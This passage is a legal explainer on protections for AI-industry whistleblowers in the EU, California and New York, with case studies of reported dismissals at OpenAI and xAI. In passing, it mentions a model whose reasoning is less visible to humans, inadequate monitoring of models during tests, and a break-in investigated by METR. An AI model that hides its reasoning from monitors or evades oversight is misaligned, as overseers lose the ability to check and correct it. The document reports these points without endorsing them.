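The legislature may have left the Office out because the Office collects information about incidents, while the Attorney General enforces the law. The gap still makes little sense for public safety, since the agency that responds to disasters should hear about them early. An employee can avoid the problem by reporting to the Attorney General and asking for the report to be sent to the Office, because SB 53 allows the Attorney General to send covered employees' reports to other state agencies.

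#### How far California keeps a name secret

SB 53 guarantees anonymity only for the internal channel at large developers. Hotline callers get weaker protection. Under FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the Attorney General, or the agency that takes over the case, must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential "during the initial review". The section does not extend that duty to any later investigation.

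The section does not forbid anonymous calls. But the Attorney General need not give anonymous callers a way to stay in touch, like the one the AI Office's inbox provides, so they may have only one chance to explain.

Other rules offer some confidentiality. According to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a company cannot obtain them through a public records request. The exemption does not mention reports from other employees, who would have to rely on general exemptions such as the one for investigation files. California's Evidence Code also lets public bodies refuse to reveal who told them in confidence about a violation of law. This privilege belongs to the public body, which can choose not to use it. It may not cover a report of a danger that involves no violation.

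The Attorney General can also send a covered employee's report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The office must first consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. SB 53 does not list the risk of exposing the employee. An employee who gives their name should therefore ask who else will receive it, and leave it out of any written summary or attachment the office might forward.

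### New York: almost any American public body

Section 740 defines a public body broadly. The definition includes:

- Congress, state legislatures and elected local bodies, as well as their members and employees;
- federal, state and local courts and juries;
- federal, state and local regulators and other public agencies;
- police and prosecutors.

An engineer in Manhattan could therefore take a dangerous test result to the state's Attorney General, the FBI or a member of the state assembly. This avoids a problem in California, where employees must report to a particular recipient if the danger breaks no rule. The definition does not mention foreign or international bodies, so a report to the EU's AI Office probably does not count.

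From 1 January 2027, employees can also report critical safety incidents through the Department of Financial Services' public channel. The Department is a state regulator, so section 740 can protect employees who report there, whether the report concerns a violation or a substantial and specific danger. An equivalent report to California's Office of Emergency Services must concern a violation to be protected.

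An employee who fills in the Department's form must still tell a supervisor first, unless one of the five exceptions applies. A form for incidents may have no obvious place to describe a danger that has not yet caused one. In that case the employee can write to the Department directly, because section 740 does not require any particular form.

The Department may choose not to review a report from the public, so an employee with evidence of a violation has reason to also contact the Attorney General, who can sue developers under the RAISE Act. Section 740 protects threats to disclose as well as disclosures, so an employee who tells a manager, "I will go to the Attorney General if we release this model without fixing it", has protection for that warning and has started the required internal step.

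Section 740 does not require a public body to keep a whistleblower's identity secret. Some agencies accept anonymous tips, but employees should check an agency's policy before contacting it.

### How much workers use these channels

The AI Office does not appear to have published how many reports it has received. Brando Benifei's remark about learning of the Hugging Face break-in from a corporate blog is only weak evidence that no insider had used the tool, because as a member of the European Parliament, he would not normally see confidential reports to the AI Office.

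Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the providers' duties. It is unclear whether any whistleblower prompted the requests, but they matter to workers because an insider can now tell the AI Office that a provider's answer was false or incomplete.

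California's Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September while monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued the company in November. Employees who contact the office now will reach one that has had to learn how frontier models are tested. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give information to a public body's investigation, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation.

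The California Attorney General's annual summary of covered employees' reports, due from January 2027, should provide the first official figures on AI whistleblowing. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires the summary to go to the legislature and the governor, and to omit anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security.

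The figures will understate how often AI workers go to the authorities. They will include only reports that the Attorney General has reviewed, so a backlog would lower the total. They will also omit reports made only to federal authorities and reports from engineers who rely on section 1102.5 because they are not covered employees. If the Attorney General has reviewed only two or three reports, even describing their subjects could identify someone, so the published account may be very short.

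Article 27 of the Directive requires member states to tell the Commission each year how many external reports their authorities received, how many investigations followed and what the outcomes were, if the figures are available centrally. The Directive does not require a separate count for AI, and these national statistics exclude reports made directly to the AI Office. The AI Office could itself publish how many reports it receives, how many concern model developers and how often it meets its own deadlines.

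## Telling outsiders, and what secrecy agreements can forbid

The EU protects some workers who disclose a breach to the press or the public, usually after an authority has failed to act. California's SB 53 and New York's section 740 offer no comparable protection. All three jurisdictions limit a company's power to block protected reports, but secrecy agreements can still forbid many other conversations, including private ones with outside safety experts. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating such conversations.

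### When the EU protects going public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive defines public disclosure as making information on breaches available "in the public domain". Article 15 protects a person who does this in any of three situations:

- **An authority did not act in time.** The person reported to an authority, whether or not they told the company first, and no appropriate action followed within the deadline.
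- **The danger is imminent or manifest.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose such a danger to the public interest, for example because there is an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- **Reporting to an authority would be risky or useless.** The person has reasonable grounds to believe that it would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

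An engineer in Munich who reported internally and heard nothing for three months must still go to an authority before going to a newspaper, unless the danger is imminent or going to the authority would be risky or useless. The authority then has three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

A reply from the authority does not always count as appropriate action. The Directive's recitals call for an objective test, linked to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach. If the authority has asked the company for its test records and is studying them, an engineer who publishes because the work seems slow will probably lose protection. If it has sent a standard letter and done nothing else, the engineer has a good case for protection.

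A report to the AI Office may not count under Article 15, because that article refers to reports made under the Directive's rules for national authorities, and the AI Office is an EU body. A court would probably count it, though, because Article 6(4) treats reports to EU bodies the same as reports to national authorities. A worker who may later want to go public can remove the doubt by sending the same report to a national authority.

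The exception for imminent or manifest danger fits some AI releases well. For example, a company might be about to publish the weights of a model that gives expert help with biological weapons, without having done the risk assessment that the AI Act requires. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, so the damage is irreversible. A missing summary of training data would fall far short of the exception's threshold.

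Fear of retaliation is harder to use. The risk has to arise from reporting to an authority, so an employee who fears retaliation only for using the company's own channel does not qualify. An employer could also point out that the AI Office accepts anonymous reports, though the contents of a report may still identify its author.

All three situations require a breach, or at least reasonable grounds to believe there is one. A worker who tells a newspaper about a lawful but dangerous project has to rely on other law, most plausibly the right to freedom of expression in the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an accounting firm's employee whom Luxembourg had fined for giving clients' tax documents to a journalist. It did so even though the tax arrangements were legal. But courts weigh the public interest in such cases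 against the harm to the employer, so a worker cannot be confident of the result.

Some member states also have their own rules protecting people who give information to the press. Article 15 does not override those rules, so a worker who qualifies for protection under one does not have to meet the Directive's conditions as well.

### Lawmakers, journalists, evaluators and lawyers

The table shows how each system treats four kinds of outsider. It assumes that the worker and the concern otherwise qualify.

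| Person told | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker | Doubtful in private; Article 15 applies to public testimony | Violations, at a hearing or inquiry; unclear for a danger reported to Congress | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor |
| Journalist | Only under Article 15 | No | No |
| Private safety evaluator | No, unless the information becomes public under Article 15 | No | No |
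| Worker's own lawyer | Not a report, but professional secrecy covers the advice | Not a report, but privilege covers the advice | Not a report, but privilege covers the advice |

New York has the most generous rule on disclosures to lawmakers, because section 740 counts legislators and their staff as public bodies. In California, protection depends on the setting. Section 1102.5, as the Institute for Law & AI quotes it, protects information given to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", so an engineer who testifies at a legislative hearing that a company lied about its safety tests is protected. The engineer would have a weaker claim after telling a state senator in a private conversation, because a single senator is not obviously a government agency.

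SB 53 does not list the state legislature among the recipients of protected reports, so a California safety researcher who testifies there about a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule might not be protected. The researcher could send the evidence to the Attorney General first. That report would be protected, but the later testimony still might not be.

In both states, if an employee tells a journalist as well as a regulator, such as the Attorney General, and is then dismissed, the company can argue that it dismissed them for talking to the journalist. Connecticut's free-speech statute might help the employee, because it can cover speech to the press on matters of public concern.

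**Outside safety evaluators** often understand a model's dangers better than any regulator, so a worried researcher may turn to them. Legal protection for the conversation depends on who runs the evaluator. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation should qualify in both states. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, does not, even though OpenAI invited it in. The Directive does not protect a private talk with METR either, because METR is not an authority and the talk does not put anything in the public domain.

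A worker's **own lawyer** is usually the safest outsider to tell. None of these laws lists lawyers as recipients of a report, but a court would be very unlikely to enforce a contract that stopped someone from getting legal advice. Article 20 of the Directive also requires member states to provide free and independent advice on reporting. In the United States, sharing documents with a lawyer is riskier than giving a general description, because federal immunity for sharing trade secrets with a lawyer covers only disclosures about suspected violations of law.

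### What a worker in the EU may reveal

Almost anything worth reporting about a frontier model is confidential. But under Article 21(2) of the Directive, a person who reports or goes public in line with its rules does not violate "any restriction on disclosure of information", provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

The necessity test limits how much a whistleblower can send and still be protected. An engineer reporting a skipped evaluation could reasonably attach the release schedule and the empty results page. Attaching the training code would be hard to justify, and the recitals exclude superfluous information from protection. Honest mistakes can still be protected, because a court asks what the engineer had reason to believe at the time.

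Article 21(3) removes liability for how the worker obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a separate crime. Under the recitals, someone who copies documents in breach of contract, reads a colleague's emails or opens files they do not normally use can still qualify, but hacking and trespass remain matters for the criminal law. That line may be unclear in practice, because some countries treat deliberately exceeding one's access to a computer system as a crime.

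If the company sues, Article 21(7) lets the worker rely on the report to seek dismissal of the case. The possible claims include defamation and breaches of copyright, secrecy, data protection rules and trade secrets. A qualifying disclosure of trade secrets also counts as lawful under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. The authority that receives a trade secret may use it only as far as proper follow-up requires.

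Under Article 24, no agreement or company policy, including an agreement to settle future disputes in private arbitration, can waive these rights. A researcher in Paris who signed a promise never to contact a regulator can therefore ignore it when making a protected report. The rest of the secrecy agreement still applies and can stop the researcher from giving the same documents to a competitor or a friend.

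Article 3 of the Directive does not change the rules on classified information or on the professional privilege of lawyers and doctors. Article 21 therefore might not protect a worker at a developer with military contracts who discloses a classified test result. It also might not protect a worker who discloses a memo in which the company's lawyers assess whether a release is legal.

A worker who goes public without meeting Article 15's conditions loses protection from dismissal. The company could also sue for breach of the secrecy agreement, because Article 21's defences apply only to reports and disclosures made under the Directive.

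### What companies may write into contracts in California and New York

Section 1107.1(a) (reproduced on FindLaw) forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report that SB 53 protects. The ban covers enforcement, so it also applies to contracts that employees signed before the law took effect. For example, a covered employee who signed a broad secrecy agreement in 2024 can still report a catastrophic danger to the Attorney General.

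Section 1107.1(b) covers contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a disclosure protected under section 1102.5. Those disclosures can concern violations of any law, such as fraud on customers, and can go to a wider range of agencies. But section 1107.1(b) only forbids developers to "enter into" such contracts, so it does not clearly cover older ones. This should rarely matter, because section 1102.5 separately bans rules and policies that prevent these reports, and a standard employment contract is arguably a policy.

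#### The trade-secret exception in section 1102.5

Subdivision (g) of section 1102.5 is a more serious difficulty. It exempts an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of "trade secret information", and an AI company can plausibly describe most of its test results and training methods that way. If a product engineer gives the Attorney General internal results proving that a public safety statement was false, the company could argue that it may dismiss the engineer for revealing them.

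A court might read the exception narrowly, because a broad reading would defeat much of the section's purpose. Section 1107.1 has no such exception, so safety staff have stronger protection than other engineers who report the same violation. Other engineers can reduce the risk by describing the violation without technical detail and telling the Attorney General which documents to ask for.

#### What a contract can still forbid

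Neither subdivision of section 1107.1 stops a developer from forbidding staff to talk to journalists or outside researchers. They also do not generally prohibit promises not to criticise the company, such as the one OpenAI asked departing staff to sign until 2024.

Since 2022, California's Silenced No More Act has restricted employment and separation agreements that stop workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and it does not limit whom they may tell. It is uncertain whether a breach of SB 53 counts as an unlawful act "in the workplace". The law does not protect disclosures about lawful dangers, and companies may still protect genuine trade secrets.

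New York's Section 740 does not ban restrictive contracts. Its definition of retaliation includes threats and penalties, so an employer that threatened to sue over a protected report could be retaliating. A court might also refuse to enforce the contract on public policy grounds, but the employee would have to win that argument, whereas a covered employee in California could point to an express ban.

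### Two federal rules on secrecy

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The act covers contractors and consultants as well as employees, so it is broader in that respect than SB 53.

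Its limits matter a great deal for AI workers:

- A danger that breaks no rule is not a suspected violation, so a researcher who reports one under SB 53 cannot rely on the immunity.
- The AI Office is not an American government body, so sending it trade secrets from San Francisco falls outside the act.
- Disclosures to journalists and private evaluators fall outside it too, unless the evaluator is simply passing a confidential report on to an official.
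- The immunity blocks trade-secret claims. It does not stop an employer from dismissing someone, and it may not block a claim for breach of contract.

The act also lets an employee who sues over retaliation share a trade secret with their lawyer and use it in court, if they file any documents containing it under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in agreements that govern confidential information. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee in a trade-secret case under the act.

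The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids any person to "impede an individual from communicating directly with the Commission staff" about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule has an exception for some information covered by legal privilege.

The rule also applies to companies that are not listed on a stock exchange. In 2023 the Commission fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. An AI worker could use the rule if, for example, a developer had falsely told investors that it tested every model before release. The rule does not help someone whose concern has nothing to do with investors.

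### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October 2026. Two of them had been involved in investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They described their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation and had worked on whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Wang co-led the programme that sets out the evidence that a model is safe. Balesni worked on evaluations of misaligned behaviour.

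#### The investigation

The case reportedly began with a news article in September about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to humans. OpenAI suspected a leak. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the company's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

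The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and that the investigators found disappearing messages turned on in the chats. That setting makes it harder to establish what the messages contained, but many people use it for ordinary privacy, so its use does not show that the messages contained secrets.

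#### What OpenAI says

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It gave a fuller statement on 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter, writing that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not publicly identify the information or the policies.

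#### What the researchers say

Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of the leak. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time", and that staff could no longer tell what was allowed if normal conduct was now grounds for dismissal.

Each also gave a separate account:

- **Korbak** said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR" was his job, and said he got no further details, ABC News reported.
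- **Balesni** said he was told that he had lost the company's trust by speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He was working on a commitment between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, and according to the letter he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.
- **Wang** said she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

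The accounts of Balesni and Wang come partly from Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. All three support whistleblowers and side with the researchers. They point out that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with independent outside evaluators. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can cooperate with evaluators and still have rules about who shares what with them.

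The dispute is therefore over what the researchers shared with outsiders and whether company procedures allowed it, not over the contact itself, which was part of the job for at least two of them. The public cannot settle either point without seeing the messages or the policies.

#### What followed

Twenty House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. According to Constantin, the letter contained 11 sets of questions, including questions about what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and such a letter does not legally require one.

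The lawmakers also wrote, citing The New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast to ship the models on time. So at least two people had warned the company internally about something close to what later happened.

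There is no public sign that any of the three researchers has brought a legal claim. California's separate lawsuit against OpenAI does not rest on retaliation against employees. But in its complaint, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, so the office has good reason to want to hear from insiders. If the three were covered employees, they can argue that SB 53's ban on restrictive contracts prevents OpenAI from using a secrecy agreement to stop them from giving the office evidence of a violation. That argument is less certain now that they are former employees.

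### How each law would treat the disputed conduct

#### California

The three probably count as covered employees, since their work was assessing and reducing the risks that SB 53 addresses. But METR and Greenblatt are not the Attorney General, a federal authority or colleagues, so SB 53 would not protect a message to either of them, even one that accurately described a catastrophic danger. Section 1102.5 would not protect it either. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, but that does not add METR to the list of recipients.

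They might have a stronger claim based on what they said inside the company. According to the Wall Street Journal, they had campaigned internally to keep AI systems open to scrutiny. If one of them told a manager that less readable reasoning created a specific catastrophic danger, or that OpenAI was ignoring its published framework, SB 53 protected that report. They would then have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and OpenAI would answer that it acted only because of how they handled information. General advocacy for openness would not be enough, because it does not identify a catastrophic danger or a violation.

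Section 1102.5 also protects someone whose employer believes they "may disclose" a violation to the government. The researchers could try to argue that OpenAI feared its information would reach regulators through METR, but nothing made public so far supports that.

A separate California rule on the phone checks, section 980 of the Labor Code, generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages. It makes an exception for messages that the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct, which would normally include a suspected leak. The employer may use those messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding. An employee who keeps messages to a lawyer or regulator on the same phone has reason to get legal advice before unlocking it.

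#### New York

If the same events had happened to staff in Manhattan, the messages to METR and Greenblatt would have no protection either, since neither recipient is a supervisor or a public body. But section 740 sets no minimum number of victims, so it would more easily cover a complaint to a manager that weaker monitoring endangered the public. The section also protects employees who object to or refuse to take part in such a practice, which fits internal campaigning quite well. The employee would still have to prove that the objection was the reason for the dismissal.

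#### The European Union

To be protected, a researcher in Paris would have to identify a breach, such as a failure to assess systemic risks under Article 55 of the AI Act. Internal reports of that breach would qualify for protection. Private messages to METR would not, because they are neither reports to an authority nor public disclosures. If METR later published what it had learned, the researcher could argue that this was a public disclosure made through METR, but would still have to meet one of the conditions in Article 15 of the EU Whistleblower Directive.

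EU law would treat an incident like Wang's more favourably than the American laws do, but only if it led to a report. If the email had shown that executives were hiding a breach, and the researcher had sent it to the AI Office, Article 21(3) would protect the researcher from liability for opening it by accident. By Wang's own account, she only told the company about the mistake, which is not whistleblowing under any of these laws.

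An employer may dismiss someone who has made a protected report if the reason is a separate and genuine breach of its rules, so OpenAI would not automatically lose a case brought by such a researcher. Courts would have to look closely at whether the company enforced those rules the same way against people who had not raised concerns.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views on X within days, and that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate then backed the same bill. CBS News'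 *Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quotes him comparing AI's development to the film *Terminator*.

The warning reached Congress quickly. One House Democrat told Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, that lawmakers should "act with urgency". Coxon does not appear to have testified before Congress, but the New York City Council held a hearing afterwards, on 5 October. The Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had asked him to appear while the city considered a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He seems to have done so, because CBS News linked that week to a video about an Anthropic whistleblower repeating a warning in testimony.

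The whistleblower laws would do little to protect Coxon for the resignation letter, even though the press called Coxon a whistleblower. A post on X is not a disclosure to any of the recipients listed in SB 53 or section 740. A general warning about the race to build powerful AI also identifies neither a breach covered by Article 15 nor a specific danger covered by the state laws. People who give such warnings are protected mainly by having already left the company and by not revealing confidential information. If they promised not to criticise the company, they could still be sued or lose their equity.

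The council testimony is different because Section 740 could protect a former employee who tells an elected local body about a particular dangerous practice at a developer. The section would be harder to apply to someone who had worked in California. The hearing concerned proposed laws rather than one company's conduct, so a witness might also need to have raised the problem with a supervisor first.

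Coxon resigned and then spoke publicly in general terms. The three OpenAI researchers, by their own account, spoke to a few specialists as part of their work and expected to keep their jobs. Neither approach fits the state laws, which are designed for an employee who takes a specific concern to a manager or a public authority.

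## Proving retaliation and what can be recovered

A company sued for retaliation usually gives another reason for what it did. In the EU, the company must justify its action once the worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm. In California, the worker must first show that the report contributed to the company's decision. New York's test is probably the hardest for workers, although section 740 sets out their remedies more clearly than the other laws do. California gives safety staff the best chance of a quick court order.

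### What counts as retaliation

Article 19 of the European Union's Whistleblower Directive lists 15 forms of retaliation. Besides dismissal, they include demotion, a transfer of duties, a bad performance assessment, ostracism and blacklisting across an industry. Threats and attempts to retaliate also count.

New York's section 740 is also broad. It forbids employers to "discharge, threaten, penalize, or in any other manner discriminate against" someone for using their rights. California's section 1107.1 doesn't define retaliation, but courts applying section 1102.5 have asked whether the employer's act materially affected the terms or conditions of the job. A cold atmosphere in meetings would probably fail that test, but a researcher who lost the computing power needed for their experiments would have a good argument.

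### Who has to prove the motive

#### The European Union

Under Article 21(5) of the Directive, the worker must establish that they reported or went public and that they suffered a detriment. The court must then presume that the detriment was retaliation, and whoever caused the detriment must prove that it was based on "duly justified grounds".

The presumption covers only the employer's motive, so the worker must still show that the report qualified for protection, for example that they had reasonable grounds to believe the company had breached the AI Act.

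Under the Directive's recitals, the employer should have to show that its action was "not linked in any way" to the report. On that reading, a company loses if the report played any part in its decision, even if it also had a genuine second reason. But the phrase appears only in a recital, so a national judge might decide that a good independent reason is enough.

#### California

Section 1107.1(g), which FindLaw reproduces, has two steps:

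1. The covered employee must show that it is more likely than not that the report was "a contributing factor" in the company's action. It need not have been the main reason.
2. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a higher standard, usually explained as "highly probable".

Other employees get the same test through section 1102.6, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), California's highest court held that a worker using section 1102.6 does not have to prove that the employer's stated reason was false, so a real performance problem is not a complete defense.

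Since 2024, section 98.6 of the Labor Code has provided a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of a report protected by section 1102.5, which covers reports of violations. Section 98.6 does not mention SB 53's whistleblower chapter, so a researcher who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule probably can't use the presumption.

#### New York

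Section 740 of the New York Labor Law forbids retaliation against an employee "because" of a protected act. It gives the employer a defence if the action was "predicated upon grounds other than" the employee's use of their rights. The section does not specify how large a part the protected act must have played in the employer's decision.

Federal courts hearing these claims have often used a method from a job-discrimination case, *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The worker offers enough evidence to suggest retaliation, the employer gives a lawful reason for its action, and the worker must then show that this reason was a pretext. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the US Supreme Court read "because" in federal discrimination law to mean that the employer would not have acted without the complaint.

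*Nassar* does not control how New York's courts read their own statute. A worker can argue that the employer must prove it had other grounds for its action, because the section labels such grounds a "defense" and employers normally have to prove their own defences. But until the state's highest court settles the point, a worker should prepare to prove that the employer would not have acted without the report.

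### One dismissal under the three tests

Suppose a safety researcher reports on 1 March 2027 that the company released a model without a required evaluation. On 22 March the company dismisses the researcher, citing poor performance. Assume the report qualifies for protection in all three places.

In Munich, the researcher produces the report and the dismissal letter and claims that the report led to the dismissal, and the company then has to justify the dismissal. In San Francisco, the dismissal falls well within the 90 days, and the three-week gap is also evidence that the report contributed to it. In Manhattan, the gap should be short enough to suggest retaliation but may not be enough to win the case. In *El Sayed v. Hilton Hotels* (2010), a discrimination case, the federal appeals court that covers New York held that timing alone does not prove pretext.

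The outcome then depends on what else the evidence shows.

| Further evidence | Munich | San Francisco | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last review was excellent, and the company has no earlier record of poor work | Researcher should win | Researcher should win | Researcher has a good case, because the stated reason looks invented |
| The work was poor, but the manager wrote that the report "did not help" | Researcher wins if the court accepts no link at all; otherwise uncertain | Researcher probably wins unless the company has strong proof that it would have acted anyway | Company probably wins if the report must have made the difference |
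| Emails show that the company had decided on the dismissal in February | Company should win | Company should win | Company should win |
| The manager who decided did not know about the report | Company should win, unless someone who knew influenced the decision | Same | Same |

The choice of law matters most in the second row. That situation is also common because few people have a spotless record and managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone.

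The requirement in the last row creates a problem for people who report anonymously. If the company suspects who wrote a report and dismisses that person, the employee will have to prove both that they sent the report and that the company suspected them. A dated copy that the company can't delete helps prove that they sent it.

American courts let a worker demand the company's internal messages before trial, so a researcher in California or New York may find an email that proves the employer's motive. Courts in Germany and much of continental Europe give workers far less access to an employer's files. A presumption against the employer therefore helps workers more there than it would in the United States.

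### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

A lawsuit in California illustrates the kind of evidence an AI worker might have. Devin Kim, a former engineer at xAI, sued the company and its owner, SpaceX, in June 2026. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) alleges that Kim repeatedly warned managers that xAI's chatbot, Grok, was biased and could help people make bombs or biological weapons. According to the complaint, Kim planned to present these issues to company leaders in the week of 15 September 2025, but on 15 September his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him at a meeting in which Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations".

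xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

Kim's allegations, if true, would help him in three ways. xAI had promoted him nine months before the dismissal, which makes poor performance a less convincing explanation. An employer that keeps changing its reasons appears to be hiding the real one. Kim also alleges that he complained about biological weapons again in July 2025, less than 90 days before the dismissal, and his suit includes a claim under section 98.6.

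xAI could answer that Kim had been raising safety issues since December 2024 and had kept his job, so the complaints can't have been the cause. It could also dispute whether the complaints had legal protection at all. The dismissal came two weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so Kim has to rely on section 1102.5 and show reasonable cause to believe that he was disclosing a violation. The complaint points to laws on weapons, consumer protection and the internet.

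The complaint quotes Ba as saying that "AI safety is useless". That is good evidence of hostility to safety work, but a company may lawfully dislike safety work. Kim needs to connect the dismissal to warnings about something he reasonably thought was illegal.

### The January 2026 dismissal at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague.

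Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false", Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. According to TechSpot, OpenAI says the dismissal had nothing to do with her views. An advisory council had also objected to adult mode, which suggests that her concerns were reasonable but is little evidence of why she lost her job.

The public can't tell which account is right. The colleague's complaint and any investigation file are not public, and a company has legitimate reasons to keep them private. A court would want to know:

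- whether the colleague complained before or after Beiermeister began to oppose adult mode;
- whether the people who decided on the dismissal had argued with her about it;
- how OpenAI had treated other executives after similar complaints.

Both explanations could be partly true. A company might investigate a genuine complaint more eagerly because the accused employee had become a nuisance. If the law protected her objections, that mixed motive could be enough for her to win under the EU's "not linked in any way" standard. In California, OpenAI would have to prove that she would have lost her job over the discrimination finding anyway, and a careful investigation by people outside the dispute might prove this. In New York, she might have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not objected.

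Any claim by Beiermeister might fail before motive is considered, though, because disagreeing with a product decision counts as whistleblowing under these laws only if it discloses a violation or danger they cover. An executive who warned that the company was about to expose children to sexual content would have a better claim, particularly in New York, than one who thought the product was bad for adults. Beiermeister does not appear to have sued.

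### What a worker can recover

The table compares the main remedies. In the EU column, national law supplies most of the detail.

| Remedy | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order before trial | Must be available | Available on "reasonable cause" to believe the company broke the law | Ordinary court rules |
| Return to the job | Depends on national law | Court can order it | Yes, or future pay instead |
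| Lost pay and equity | "Full compensation" | Yes, as damages | Lost wages, benefits and "other remuneration" |
| Distress | Yes, according to the recitals, but some national laws limit it | Yes, in a wrongful termination claim | Not listed |
| Punitive damages | Not required | Possible in a wrongful termination claim | If the violation was "willful, malicious or wanton" |
| Legal fees | Depends on national law | Court may award them to a worker who wins | Court may award them to either side |
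| Time limit | Depends on national law | Normally three years for a claim under the statute, two for wrongful termination | Two years |

Section 1107.1 implies that covered employees can sue, but it does not list damages or reinstatement as remedies. Section 1107.1(j) preserves their remedies under other state laws. The most useful of these is the claim for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, which judges developed and Kim has also brought. New York's courts have refused to create a general claim of that kind, so an employee there depends much more on section 740.

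Equity may be worth more than salary at a frontier developer. Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing almost $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI. Section 740's "other remuneration" should cover shares that a dismissed employee would have earned, but valuing shares in a private company usually requires expert witnesses.

In New York, a court can order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the claim was "without basis in law or in fact". An honest claim that narrowly fails should not meet that description. California's section 1107.1(f) authorises fees only for a successful plaintiff. In France, a judge can order the employer to contribute to a whistleblower's legal costs while the case is still running.

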